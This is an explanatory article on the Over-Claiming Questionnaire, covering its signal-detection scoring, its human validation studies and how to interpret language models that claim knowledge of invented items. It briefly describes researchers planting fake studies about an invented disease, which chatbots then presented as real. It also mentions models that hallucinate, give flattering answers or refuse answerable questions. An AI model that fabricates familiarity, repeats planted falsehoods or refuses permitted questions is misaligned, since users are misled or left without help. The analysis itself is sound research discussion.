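# Overclaiming of knowledge about nonexistent items as a measure of self-enhancement in language models

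## Overclaiming and the question it raises about language models

The over-claiming technique is a method from personality psychology for measuring how much people exaggerate their knowledge. A researcher asks respondents how familiar they are with each item on a list of names, terms and works. Most of the items are real, and the rest are foils that the researcher made up. Anyone who claims to know a foil has overclaimed, and the researcher can tell this without checking anything else about that person. Psychologists who use the technique often take overclaiming as a sign of self-enhancement, a tendency to describe oneself more favourably than the facts warrant.

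Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also make claims about things that don't exist. We can give a model the same sort of list and count the foils it claims to know, but it's an open question whether we can read the count as a sign of self-enhancement, as we do with people. An example with one foil shows why.

"Cholarine" is a foil from the original questionnaire. If a chemistry student rates her familiarity with it at 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, she might be thinking of chlorine, or she might believe she knows it because she sees herself as someone who knows chemistry. She might also be bluffing to avoid looking ignorant, or most things might look familiar to her. If someone asks a chatbot "What is cholarine used for?" and gets a paragraph about disinfectants, confusion with chlorine is just as easy to imagine. Bluffing and a proud self-view are harder to attribute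 to the chatbot, because they require an opinion of oneself, or at least a reason to care what others think. The question also presupposes that cholarine exists, which a rating scale that includes zero mostly doesn't.

Nearly all the evidence about what overclaiming means comes from studies of people, many of them university students, and psychologists disagree about how to interpret it. Almost nobody has given the original questionnaire to a language model. Much of what we can say about overclaiming in models is therefore extrapolated from studies of people, and it deserves less trust than direct measurements of models would.

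### What the foils were meant to fix

*The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003), which made the method popular in psychology, traces the term to a consumer survey that Phillips and Clancy published in 1972. They asked people to rate their familiarity with a set of nonexistent consumer items and added up the ratings.

According to Franzen and Mader (2019), in *Do Phantom Questions Measure Social Desirability?*, Phillips and Clancy used the invented items mainly to validate another questionnaire, the Crowne–Marlowe scale. Survey researchers use its 33 true-or-false statements to spot socially desirable responding (giving answers that make one look good). For example, respondents get a point for marking "I have never intensely disliked anyone" as true.

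But some people may never have intensely disliked anyone. They get the same point as someone who answers to look good, and the researcher can't tell the two apart from the answers alone. As Franzen and Mader put it, the scale lacks true values. Paulhus and colleagues make the same complaint about swearing, since a researcher can't know whether someone who denies ever doing it is being honest. *Socially Desirable Responding*, a short account of the Paulhus Lab's research, gives this as the reason for turning to overclaiming. Desirability scales mix up how flatteringly a person answers with what the person is actually like, and psychologists haven't found a way to separate them.

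Another way to address the problem is to ask people to compare themselves with the average person and treat a high rating as inflated, but some people really are above average, so this method has the same flaw. A better approach is to compare the self-rating with an outside criterion, for instance a student's opinion of her own intelligence with her score on an IQ test. Paulhus and colleagues regard these discrepancy measures as the most convincing of the older options. However, they are laborious because every respondent needs a second, objective measurement, and statisticians disagree about how to compute the gap.

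The researcher knows the objective half of that comparison before the survey starts, because the correct familiarity rating for a foil such as cholarine is zero for everyone. Survey researchers have looked for other questions whose correct answers are known in advance, such as whether the respondent has ever received a donated organ. Schnapp (2023), in *The Randomized Overclaiming Method (ROME)*, points out that these work less well, since a few people have received one and it isn't clear that saying so makes anybody look good.

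Claiming to know a foil doesn't reveal the respondent's motive. Schnapp states that before counting claimed foils as socially desirable responding, a researcher has to assume that the respondent can't truly know the item and that claiming to know it is desirable for that respondent. He calls the second assumption debatable. Someone who doesn't care about opera, for example, gains little by pretending to recognise one. For his own survey, which mixed real English words with invented ones such as "pulsh" and "quirty", Schnapp therefore recruited German speakers with good English and dropped those who said that their English didn't matter much to them. For a language model, the first assumption is usually safe, provided that the foil really is new, but it's much less clear what would make a claim desirable.

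### The Over-Claiming Questionnaire

Phillips and Clancy's list had no real items, so it could not show whether people who claimed to know several fake products also knew an unusual number of real ones. In 1990 Paulhus and Bruce presented a larger instrument, the Over-Claiming Questionnaire (OCQ), which mixes real and fake items.

The full version has 150 items in 10 categories, each with 12 real items and 3 foils. The categories are: physical science, biological science, literary works, writers and their characters, history, language, fine arts, consumer products, popular culture, and a combined category for social science and law. The real items come from the lists at the back of *Cultural Literacy*, E. D. Hirsch's book on what an educated American should know. Respondents rate every item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well), and any rating above 0 for a foil is an overclaim.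 Later versions cover fashion, sport, television and vocabulary, and Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* describes a 5-point scale instead of the original 7-point one.

Paulhus and colleagues printed a sample page that lists, under the heading "Physical Sciences", real items such as the Manhattan Project, asteroid, nuclear fusion, hydroponics and photon alongside the foils cholarine, ultra-lipid and plates of parallax. The foils are meant to look like plausible members of the category. A tired student could easily confuse "plates of parallax" with plate tectonics, which is on the same page.

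Other researchers were using foils at about the same time for narrower purposes. Stanovich and Cunningham (1992) gave people a list of authors in which half the names were fake. They treated false claims as noise, and subtracted the claim rate for fake authors from the rate for real ones to get a cleaner estimate of literary knowledge. The OCQ's designers wanted to measure both false claims and knowledge. They got both from one set of ratings by using signal detection theory, a statistical method that separately estimates how well someone distinguishes real items from fake ones and how readily they say yes.

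The choice of foils also matters, because some are harder than others. Paulhus and colleagues acknowledge that people who have heard of chlorine may be more likely to claim they know "cholarine" than people who haven't. Some respondents may take the word for a typing error. The researchers kept the foils that "worked", meaning those that helped to distinguish narcissists from everyone else, and they note that there was no systematic procedure for choosing items. Because such confusion was a concern, Franzen and Mader wrote two versions of each question, one with a fictitious item that was easy to confuse with something real and one with an item that was hard to confuse with anything. One easily confused item was "WIO", which appeared in a list of international organisations and differs from "WHO" by one letter.

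This problem seems even worse for chatbots than for students. A useful chatbot has to understand misspelt words, so a model that treats "cholarine" as a misspelt "chlorine" is usually doing what its users want. This is an inference rather than a finding, but it suggests that near-miss foils will measure something other than self-enhancement.

### Self-enhancement, believed and performed

A student who rates herself the cleverest in her seminar but scores in the middle of it on an IQ test has self-enhanced, whether or not she believes her rating. Psychologists distinguish between these two cases.

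Self-deceptive enhancement is self-enhancement that the respondent believes. The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, another questionnaire by Paulhus, measures it with statements like "I am a completely rational person", a sample item from UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)*. Someone who strongly agrees with that statement in private, with nothing to gain, probably believes it.

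Impression management is describing oneself favourably for an audience, without necessarily believing the description. A sample item is "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke". A job applicant who denies this, despite remembering laughing at one the night before, is managing an impression.

Overclaiming could be an instance of either. Paulhus and colleagues argue that it's mainly self-deceptive, partly because people overclaim even on anonymous questionnaires. Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, think that it can also reveal deliberate faking, as long as the respondent wants something (in one of their studies, a firefighting job) and the items look relevant to getting it. Others doubt that self-enhancement is the main explanation. Franzen and Mader found that overclaiming went with a lack of knowledge and was unrelated to social desirability.

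Neither form applies neatly to a language model. Self-deceptive enhancement requires a belief about oneself, and it's unclear what would count as one in a model. Impression management is hard to test for because a chatbot always has an audience, so a psychologist can't check whether it would make the same claims with nobody to impress.

### How a model comes to answer a question

A developer builds a language model in stages, two of which matter for overclaiming. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model learns many facts this way because they help it predict the text. But pretraining rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true. For example, the name of a class of chemical is a likely continuation of "Cholarine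 is a".

Next, in instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of requests with good responses, and usually on ratings of its own responses, until it answers questions like an assistant instead of continuing a page. If nearly all of the example questions have answers, the model may well learn to answer whatever it is asked. It also learns to talk in the first person, which makes a sentence like "Yes, I'm familiar with cholarine" possible.

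Researchers call it hallucination when a model produces fluent output that nothing in its training data or input supports. The disinfectant paragraph about cholarine would be an example, but bixonimania is a less clear case. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes how a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up this skin condition in 2024, blamed it on screens and eye-rubbing, and uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server. Several popular chatbots then treated it as a real diagnosis, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Those answers are alarming as medical advice, but bixonimania isn't a clean foil because the team had left text about it where models could pick it up. A chatbot that repeats the planted claims is relying on a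 false source rather than making up the content itself, as it would be if it described cholarine.

A model abstains when its response gives no information about the item. It might admit that it doesn't know, deny that the item exists, or decline to discuss it. Developers train models to abstain for two unrelated reasons, and both kinds of training are called refusal training. One teaches a model to decline when it lacks the knowledge, and the other teaches it to decline when the request looks dangerous, however much it knows. If a user asks how to make an invented nerve agent and the model refuses on safety grounds, it does well on a simple count of false claims because it hasn't claimed to know the substance, but it may still have treated the substance as real. Both kinds of training can also go too far and cause false refusals, where the model abstains on a real item that it could have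 answered questions about.

### Four ways to read a model's false claim

Suppose a model gives cholarine a 4 or explains what it's for. The interpretation closest to the original psychology is that the model has a flattering self-image. On this view, training has left it with a general tendency to present itself as knowledgeable, and the foil brings this out. If so, the model should also overrate itself elsewhere, for instance when it predicts its own exam results. Researchers do study models in these terms. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) treats socially desirable responding in models' answers to personality questionnaires as a distortion, measurable by changing the instructions and comparing the answers. This doesn't require the model to believe anything, and the idea that models have a self-image has less support than the idea that their answers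 are flattering. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that what models say about themselves describes other models about as well. A model could still repeat a flattering stock description of AI assistants in general, but that would be an odd form of self-enhancement because the description isn't specific to the model.

A second possibility, which doesn't involve self-enhancement, is that the model fails to recognise that it doesn't know the item and answers as it would about any chemical. Something similar happens in people. In *The Nature of Overclaiming*, Williams, Paulhus and Nathanson (2002) found that students who tended to "remember" items they had never been shown also overclaimed more, whatever their level of narcissism. Models, however, may have some signal of unfamiliarity they could use. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025)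 estimated familiarity from the probabilities that models give to each next token, and found that synthetic statements were the least familiar of all the types it compared, even though their wording partly matched the others. This is only suggestive, because statements aren't single terms. If the result also holds for foils, the failure lies in how the model uses the signal, and ignorance alone doesn't explain it.

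A model may also overclaim because it goes along with the question. "What is cholarine used for?" presupposes that cholarine exists, and a model that tends to be helpful may answer as if it does. The same model might answer "no" to "Have you heard of cholarine?". If this explanation is right, the false claim is largely due to the wording, and changing the wording should make such claims less common. The OCQ puts fairly little pressure on the model to overclaim, since 0 is an acceptable answer to every item, although listing cholarine under "Physical Sciences" suggests that it belongs there.

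Finally, the model may be playing a role, answering a questionnaire written for people as a person it has made up. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) briefly tried an overclaiming questionnaire on GPT and dropped it after two perfect scores. On the study's personality tests, GPT answered as a "pretend self", and it chose a male one so often that the study compared its results with norms for men. If the character is a veteran chemist, claiming to know an obscure compound fits the role. This explanation is the hardest to separate from a flattering self-image, because "knowledgeable assistant" is also a role, and instruction tuning puts the model into it before any testing begins. A researcher can assign a different character, such as a cautious first-year student, and see whether the claims of familiarity drop. If they do, the score depended on the character, and it would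 be a mistake to report it as a fixed trait of the model.

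## How overclaiming is scored

To compare respondents, Paulhus and colleagues score their answers using signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, for example to measure how well someone hears a quiet tone. In the OCQ, the real items take the place of the tone and the foils take the place of silence.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose any rating above 0 counts as a claim. Claiming a real item such as "photon" is then a hit, and rating it 0 is a miss. Claiming a foil such as "cholarine" is a false alarm, and rating it 0 is a correct rejection.

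Two rates summarise these outcomes, because every real item that isn't a hit is a miss and every foil that isn't a false alarm is a correct rejection. The hit rate (H) is the share of real items that the respondent claims to know, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of foils that the respondent claims to know. In the first study of their 2003 paper, Paulhus and colleagues gave the OCQ to 137 Canadian psychology students and found an overall hit rate of .44 and a false-alarm rate of .25, or about 53 of the 120 real items and seven or eight of the 30 foils.

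Counting correct answers can be misleading. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test for faces. One participant recognises 84% of the faces she saw earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also 50% of the new ones. The first has more correct answers overall (84% against 74%), yet the two participants may have equally good memories, and the second may just say yes more readily. To see why, we need assumptions about what happens before a person answers.

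### From the rates to d′ and the bias index

Signal detection theory assumes that every item feels familiar to some degree, and that the respondent claims an item if the feeling is stronger than a threshold, called the criterion. Real items feel more familiar than foils on average, but a foil such as cholarine might feel more familiar than a real item such as hydroponics. The standard version also assumes that familiarity follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) for each kind of item, and that the two curves are equally wide.

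Under these assumptions, each rate shows how far the threshold is from the centre of a curve. The z transform converts the rate into that distance, measured in standard deviations. A rate of .50 becomes 0, a rate of .84 becomes about 1, and a rate of .16 becomes about −1. The two scores follow from this:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias index = ½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The accuracy index, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so it's 0 for someone who can't tell real items from foils at all. The bias index is how far the threshold lies below the midpoint between the curves. It's positive for respondents who claim items readily and negative for cautious ones. Wixted's two participants both have a d′ of about 2, but their bias indexes are 0 and about +1.

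The sign of the bias index is easy to get wrong because papers define it differently. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the usual formula for the criterion, c, which has a minus sign in front, so a high c means caution. Paulhus and colleagues reversed the sign so that a high score would mean more claiming. Recent papers on language models keep the original sign, including *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models act. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the "yes" response is a refusal, so a low c means that the model refuses readily. Comparing these numbers with an overclaiming score therefore requires checking both the sign and what counts as a "yes".

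For the students' rates, z(.44) is about −0.15 and z(.25) is about −0.67, which gives a d′ of about 0.52 and a bias index of about −0.41. The students were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling real items from foils. Their negative bias index means that they were cautious on balance, but they still claimed a quarter of the foils. The index is mainly useful for comparing respondents.

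These two figures are only illustrative because they come from the group's rates at a single cutoff. Paulhus and colleagues calculated the published scores for each student separately and averaged them over several cutoffs. Averaging before the z transform gives a different result from averaging after it because the transform isn't linear. For example, if two students have false-alarm rates of .05 and .45, their average rate is .25, which has a z value of −0.67, but the average of their separate z values is −0.89.

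### Why there are six cutoffs

Counting any rating above 0 as a claim ignores how strong the claim is. A student who gives every foil a 1 ("I might have heard of it") gets the same false-alarm rate as one who gives every foil a 6, even though the second is overclaiming more.

The 0–6 scale allows six cutoffs between "no" and "yes". Paulhus and colleagues first counted ratings of 1 or more as claims, then ratings of 2 or more, and so on up to ratings of 6 only. They calculated d′ and the bias index at each cutoff and averaged them to get the student's final scores. Paulhus and Harms (2004) explain in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* that they wanted to "exploit all the data". With this method, a student who rates every foil 1 has a false-alarm rate of 1 at the lowest cutoff and 0 at the other five, while a student who rates every foil 6 has a rate of 1 at all six.

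The same procedure works for shorter scales. *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* describes it for a scale from 0 to 2, which has two cutoffs. If a language model answered only 0 or 6 on a scale from 0 to 6, all six cutoffs would give the same pair of rates, so using more than one would add no information.

### Why not just count the foils?

The false-alarm rate is the most intuitive measure of overclaiming, as Paulhus and colleagues admit, but they had two reasons for not using it as their main score. First, it often rises with the hit rate, so it partly reflects how much people know or say they know about real things. Second, it ignores the 120 real items, on which people can exaggerate too, and a score from 30 answers is less reliable than one from 150. In practice, they got similar results with it.

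Paulhus and colleagues also rejected beta, then the most popular measure of response bias, because they needed a score that still means something for people who know little about a topic. Beta compares the heights of the two bell curves at the respondent's threshold. Its logarithm equals c times d′, so as d′ approaches zero, beta approaches its neutral value of 1 wherever the threshold is. Someone who claims 80% of the real items and 80% of the foils can't tell them apart, so his d′ is 0 and beta shows no bias, although he has claimed 24 things that don't exist. His bias index, by contrast, is +0.84.

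The bias index isn't a pure measure of false claims either. It equals z(F) + ½d′, so it goes up with accuracy when the false-alarm rate stays the same. Suppose two people each claim 3 of the 30 foils, but one claims half of the real items and the other claims 90% of them. Their bias indexes are −0.64 and 0. The second person looks readier to claim things, but she may simply know more. This is a serious problem when scoring language models, which have probably seen nearly all of the real items in training.

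### Accuracy and bias in the same regression

Paulhus and colleagues deal with this by always using the two scores, d′ and the bias index, together. To test whether overclaiming is related to another trait, they put both scores into a regression, which estimates how each relates to the trait while holding the other constant. Among people with the same d′, the bias index can differ only if their false-alarm rates differ, so the regression recovers something close to what the foils were meant to measure.

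Paulhus and Harms argue for holding one score constant when correlating the other with a trait, because each score can hide the other's relationship with the trait. Statisticians call this suppression. In the first study of their 2004 paper, the correlation between accuracy and IQ rose from .46 to .51 once they held bias constant. The correlation between accuracy and bias was −.26 in that study but +.21 in the first study of the 2003 paper, so it's hard to know in advance whether the uncorrected correlations will be too high or too low.

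Paulhus and colleagues also offer a simpler method for researchers who don't want to calculate signal detection scores. The researcher partials the hit rate out of the false-alarm rate, which statistically removes whatever the hit rate can predict. In their fourth study, with 157 students, this adjustment raised the correlation between the false-alarm rate and self-esteem from .17 to .26.

Both methods need a sample of respondents. Someone who tests a single language model cannot run a regression, and would do better to report both rates than a bias index alone.

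Papers may mean different scores by "overclaiming". *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence* (Lechuga and Jones, 2024) used a 36-item questionnaire with invented biblical items such as "The Journey of Aruk", and treated a low d′ as high overclaiming. A very cautious person who claims 10% of the real items and 5% of the foils has a d′ of only 0.36. The mean in the paper's studies was above 0.9, so she would count as more of an overclaimer than the average respondent, although her bias index of −1.46 suggests the opposite.

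### What a perfect score looks like

The formulas don't work for a respondent who makes no mistakes, as GPT did in the 2023 study mentioned earlier, because the z transform of 1 is infinite and that of 0 is minus infinity. One solution is the loglinear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of real items and to the number of foils. Stanislaw and Todorov say the most common remedy is a different one that adjusts only the extreme rates, but they note that it may work less well. They also report that advocates of the loglinear correction recommend applying it to every respondent, whereas the *Brief Guide* applies it only to rates of 0 or 1.

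With 120 hits out of 120, the corrected hit rate is 120.5/121, or about .996. With no false alarms out of 30, the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/31, or about .016. The two rates have z values of about 2.64 and −2.14, which give a d′ of 4.78 and a bias index of about +0.25.

The positive bias index comes only from the unequal numbers of items. Half an item is a smaller share of 121 than of 31, so the corrected hit rate ends up closer to 1 than the false-alarm rate does to 0. If the questionnaire had as many foils as real items, the bias index would be exactly 0. The correction does something similar to respondents who give the same answer every time:

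| Respondent | Real items claimed | Foils claimed | d′ | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (group rates, uncorrected) | 44% | 25% | 0.52 | −0.41 |
| Perfect score | 120 of 120 | 0 of 30 | 4.78 | +0.25 |
| Claims everything | 120 of 120 | 30 of 30 | 0.50 | +2.39 |
| Claims nothing | 0 of 120 | 0 of 30 | −0.50 | −2.39 |

A respondent who claims to know every item has shown no ability to spot foils, but gets almost the same d′ as the students. The perfect scorer, who never overclaimed, has a higher bias index than the students. If a researcher reported only that a model had a higher bias index than the students, readers might well conclude that the model overclaims more.

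A perfect score also leaves the true false-alarm rate uncertain. A model that would claim 9.5% of all foils of this kind still has a 5% chance of claiming none of the 30 (.905^30 ≈ .05), so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 9.5%. At that rate, and with the same hits, the bias index would be about +0.67 instead of +0.25. Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 300 foils without a single claim.

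When rates are extreme, Wixted advises fixing the test where possible, since such rates often mean that the test is too easy or too short. For language models, this would mean using more foils and more obscure real items.

### When the assumptions fail

The assumption that the two curves are equally wide is often doubtful. The OCQ's real items range from asteroid to hydroponics, so their familiarity may well vary more than that of the foils. Suppose the curve for real items is twice as wide as the curve for foils, and its centre is one foil standard deviation higher. Someone whose threshold is at the centre of the foils' curve claims 69% of the real items and 50% of the foils, for a d′ of 0.5. Someone with the same feelings of familiarity, but a threshold two foil standard deviations higher, claims 31% and 2%, for a d′ of about 1.5. The second person is only more cautious, but she seems to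 be much better at recognising foils. Similarly, training that only makes a model more cautious could appear to improve its knowledge.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that researchers can detect this problem from ratings but not from yes-or-no answers. The researcher plots z(H) against z(F) at each cutoff and fits a straight line. The slope is 1 if the curves are equally wide, and in the example above it would be 0.5. Some alternatives to d′ don't need equal widths, such as the area under the curve that plots hit rates against false-alarm rates, but they replace only the accuracy index. For measuring accuracy, Wixted recommends the kind of task that shows a real item and a foil together and asks which one is real, because it has no threshold. For the same reason, it can't measure overclaiming.

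The assumption of a single familiarity scale is harder to check. Some psychologists think people either recognise an item or don't, and guess when they don't. Wixted notes that simple scores such as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate usually depend on this all-or-nothing view, though Paulhus and Harms got similar results with that score and with d′. Some answers may have little to do with familiarity, but the formulas still score them. A student who takes "cholarine" for a typing error is rating chlorine, and a model that refuses to discuss an invented nerve agent on safety grounds isn't reporting that the name is unfamiliar.

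Some evidence suggests that accuracy and bias are roughly separable in language models, although it comes from judgments about texts, not familiarity ratings. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether changes meant to shift a model's response bias would leave d′ unchanged. The changes mostly moved the criterion, but d′ also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons with no rates at an extreme, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ did so in three. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together, so a model's bias index is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the exact wording of the questions.

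## What overclaiming measures in people

A student's bias index measures how readily she claims to know things, but its formula doesn't include her opinion of herself. To treat the index as a measure of self-enhancement, psychologists need evidence that people with high scores also overrate themselves in other ways. Paulhus and colleagues reported the first substantial evidence of this in 2003, from four studies of Canadian students. Several later teams, some with much larger samples, found little sign of this pattern.

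### The validation studies

In a 1990 study of 44 students by Paulhus and colleagues, bias scores correlated .40 with how much general knowledge the students thought they had, and accuracy scores correlated .48 with IQ. When the students took the questionnaire again eight weeks later, their bias scores correlated .80 with their first ones. Students who overclaimed in one category also tended to do so in the others. To check whether some people simply use the high end of any rating scale, the researchers reversed the scale for one category. Its correlations with the other categories didn't change.

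Study 1 used the 137 psychology students whose hit and false-alarm rates appear above. After filling in questionnaires, they met in groups of four or five strangers for 20 minutes a week over seven weeks, and then rated themselves and each other. They also took a 12-minute IQ test. One questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, measures ordinary vanity and self-importance, not a disorder. It asks people to choose between paired statements such as "I would make a great leader" and "I am just an average person".

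The researchers then used accuracy and bias together to predict each of the other measures:

| Measure | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test | .52 | .17 |
| Narcissism | −.15 | .35 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement | .11 | .30 |
| Impression management | −.15 | −.15 |
| Self-rated ability, beyond what IQ predicts | .13 | .25 |
| Self-rated personality, beyond what peers' ratings predict | .03 | .22 |

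The numbers are standardised regression coefficients. The .35 means that, among students with the same accuracy, those whose bias was one standard deviation higher were about a third of a standard deviation more narcissistic. Coefficients of .15 or less in this table aren't statistically significant.

The last two rows are the most persuasive because they compare students' opinions of themselves with an IQ score or with the opinions of people who had spent seven weeks talking to them. Group members also rated the overclaimers as more boastful and egotistical (.35). The one awkward result is the .17 for IQ, because the paper's subtitle describes the method as independent of ability, but students with higher IQs were slightly more willing to claim knowledge.

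In Study 2, 239 students rated 90 items. Half of the cover sheets said that some items did not exist, and the other half said that some were very difficult. Students warned about nonexistent items claimed less (an effect of .19). Narcissists still claimed more than other students (.26), and the warning lowered their claims by about as much as everyone else's.

Paulhus and colleagues think the warning worked by making students worry about the embarrassment of claiming to know something fake. That may be right, but a student who only wanted to be accurate should also become more cautious once she knows that some items are invented. The drop in overclaiming therefore doesn't show that students had been trying to look good.

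The researchers also asked everyone afterwards whether they had seen the warning. Narcissists were more likely to say yes, apparently whether or not they had received it. This is also overclaiming, and it complicates the main result because the analysis kept only those warned students who reported noticing the warning. Some narcissists may have stayed in the warned group without having read the warning, and they would have had no reason to claim less.

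Study 3 tested whether people overclaim more when they are trying to impress. Seventy-six students answered one 30-item version of the questionnaire honestly, then answered another to make the best possible impression. Their answers were anonymous, and they all knew about the foils. Bias rose by about half a standard deviation in the second version, judging by the reported test statistic (t = 4.5). The same instruction had an effect about five times as large on a short personality questionnaire. The students evidently saw less to gain from claiming unknown terms than from calling themselves sociable or intelligent, or the warning about foils held them back.

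Narcissism correlated .21 with bias in the honest condition and .17 in the other. Paulhus and colleagues report both correlations as significant, but with 76 people a correlation has to reach about .19 to be significant even on the more lenient one-tailed test, so .17 falls short. An analysis of both conditions together did find that narcissists claimed more. The researchers used a statistical correction to estimate that the correlations would have been .34 and .29 with full-length questionnaires.

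Study 4 addressed the debate over whether flattering illusions are good for people. Paulhus and colleagues compared the bias scores of 157 students with several measures of psychological adjustment. Students with higher bias had higher self-esteem (.30), called themselves more resilient (.25) and rated themselves as better adjusted (.21). But friends and relatives who knew them well didn't rate them as better adjusted (−.11, not significant). Bias again correlated with narcissism (.19) and self-deceptive enhancement (.24), though both correlations were weaker than in Study 1.

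### Do overclaimers believe themselves?

Paulhus and colleagues conclude from these results that "chronic over-claimers really believe their exaggerated claims of knowledge". Their evidence is that overclaiming correlated with self-deceptive enhancement, which is meant to measure exaggeration that people sincerely believe, but not with impression management in either study that measured it. It also didn't correlate with self-monitoring, the habit of watching and adjusting the impression one makes. And students overclaimed even when their answers were anonymous and nobody had asked them to look good, which gave them little reason to lie.

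Paulhus and colleagues limit their claim that overclaiming is sincere to people who overclaim habitually, in conditions where they have little to gain. Study 3 shows that people can also raise their claims on purpose, and Paulhus and colleagues describe the total score as a mixture of a lasting trait and a response to the situation.

The lack of correlation between overclaiming and impression management is weaker evidence against bluffing than it looks. The impression management scale asks about good behaviour, such as never swearing. Paulhus and colleagues distinguish between exaggerating one's talents and exaggerating one's virtue, and they place overclaiming with talents and the impression management scale with virtue. A student who wants to seem clever but doesn't care about seeming virtuous could bluff about cholarine and still score low on the scale. The two measures may therefore fail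 to correlate because they concern different subjects, even if people are bluffing.

People can also sincerely believe they know a nonexistent item without having a flattering reason for the belief. A student might think she has heard of cholarine because it reminds her of chlorine. She believes her answer, but her mistake is about a word rather than about herself. To count her answer as self-enhancement, we would need to know that she made the mistake partly because she thinks highly of her knowledge, or wants to.

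### False claims from memory and inference

On the rival account, people can overclaim because it is hard to know that they have never come across something. Someone who reads "ultra-lipid" on a questionnaire may find it familiar because she has seen "ultra" and "lipid" separately. She may also reason that the term probably came up when she studied biology, since it is on a list of scientific terms. Either the familiarity or the reasoning can lead her to give a rating of 2 or 3 without any wish to look knowledgeable.

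People may also differ consistently in how familiar an item must feel before they say they know it. This would explain why bias scores in the 1990 study were stable over eight weeks and across topics. A low threshold can last as long as a high opinion of oneself, so stability, which is often taken as a sign of a personality trait, doesn't by itself show that the scores measure self-enhancement.

The best-known evidence for this account comes from the same laboratory as the original technique. In 2002, Williams, Paulhus and Nathanson found a link between false memories and overclaiming that didn't depend on narcissism. Paulhus and colleagues accept this and say that memory bias adds noise to overclaiming as a measure of self-enhancement. Calling it noise assumes that the questionnaire mainly measures self-enhancement. If memory bias affects scores more than narcissism does, the questionnaire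 is mostly a memory test.

Müller and Moshagen argued in 2018 that overclaiming shares processes with hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's earlier guess as closer to the truth than it was. Someone who can't recall her guess reconstructs it, and what she has since learned influences the reconstruction. Similarly, someone who can't recall whether she has met a term may reconstruct an answer from what seems plausible. According to *Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire*, Müller and Moshagen see this process as probably automatic and unrelated to deliberate self-presentation. In two papers from 2019, they reported that overclaiming questionnaires failed to detect self-serving distortion.

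The same review cites Goecke and colleagues (2020), who tested several competing explanations and found overclaiming largely independent of both self-enhancement and the ability to fake. It also cites Steger and colleagues (2021), who found no link between overclaiming and cheating on a knowledge test. If overclaimers were bluffing, one might expect such a link, since looking up the answers is another way to appear to know more than one does. By contrast, Bensch and colleagues (2019) found that overclaiming was a distinct sign of positive distortion in self-reports, but also that it was independent of other personality measures, so their result doesn't support the link with narcissism.

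If overclaiming were only a matter of loose familiarity, as a pure memory account holds, it's unclear why fellow students in Study 1 would notice that overclaimers brag. Defenders of the memory account can answer that people draw on beliefs about themselves, as well as beliefs about words, when they infer whether they have met a term. A person who thinks she knows a lot about science has more reason to conclude that she has met an unfamiliar scientific term. Her self-view would then affect her answer, even if she had no wish to impress anyone, including herself.

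### People who think they are experts

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tested this idea in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). They asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then how familiar they were with a list of financial concepts, some of which were invented. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed familiarity with more of the invented concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. In a second study, people who thought they knew biology overclaimed in biology in particular.

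A general wish to look good is hard to square with people overclaiming more in some subjects than in others, because someone with that wish should overclaim in every subject. This variation is still compatible with the earlier finding that people who overclaim in one category tend to overclaim in others, since people may have both an overall tendency to claim knowledge and particular areas in which they claim more.

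Atir and colleagues also warned some participants that the list contained fictitious concepts. *Impossible Knowledge*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, reports that the warning did not reduce the effect of self-perceived expertise. The summary presents this as a sign that people were making honest mistakes, because someone who was lying would be expected to stop when they risked getting caught.

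This is compatible with Study 2 of the 2003 paper, even though a warning did reduce claims there. That warning lowered the average level of claiming but didn't change the gap between narcissists and other people. The gap that persisted in 2015 was between people who felt expert and people who didn't. So a warning can make everyone more cautious without changing who claims the most. For the same reason, the persistent gap is weaker evidence of honesty than the summary suggests. If narcissists were bluffing and the warning made everyone bluff less by the same amount, the gap would still be there.

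The geography experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed people's self-views instead of only measuring them. They raised some participants' opinion of their knowledge of North American geography, and then asked about real and made-up places. These participants were much more likely to claim familiarity with made-up places such as Lake Othello, Wisconsin, and Cashmere, Oregon. Their memory for place names had not changed, except perhaps in how they used it, so a flattering belief about oneself can cause overclaiming.

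This experiment supports Paulhus and colleagues if any inflated self-view counts as self-enhancement. If self-enhancement requires a motive, the experiment leaves the question open, because participants may simply have drawn a reasonable conclusion from what they had been led to believe. They may also have had a motive, since someone who has just learned that she is good at geography may want to protect that new image.

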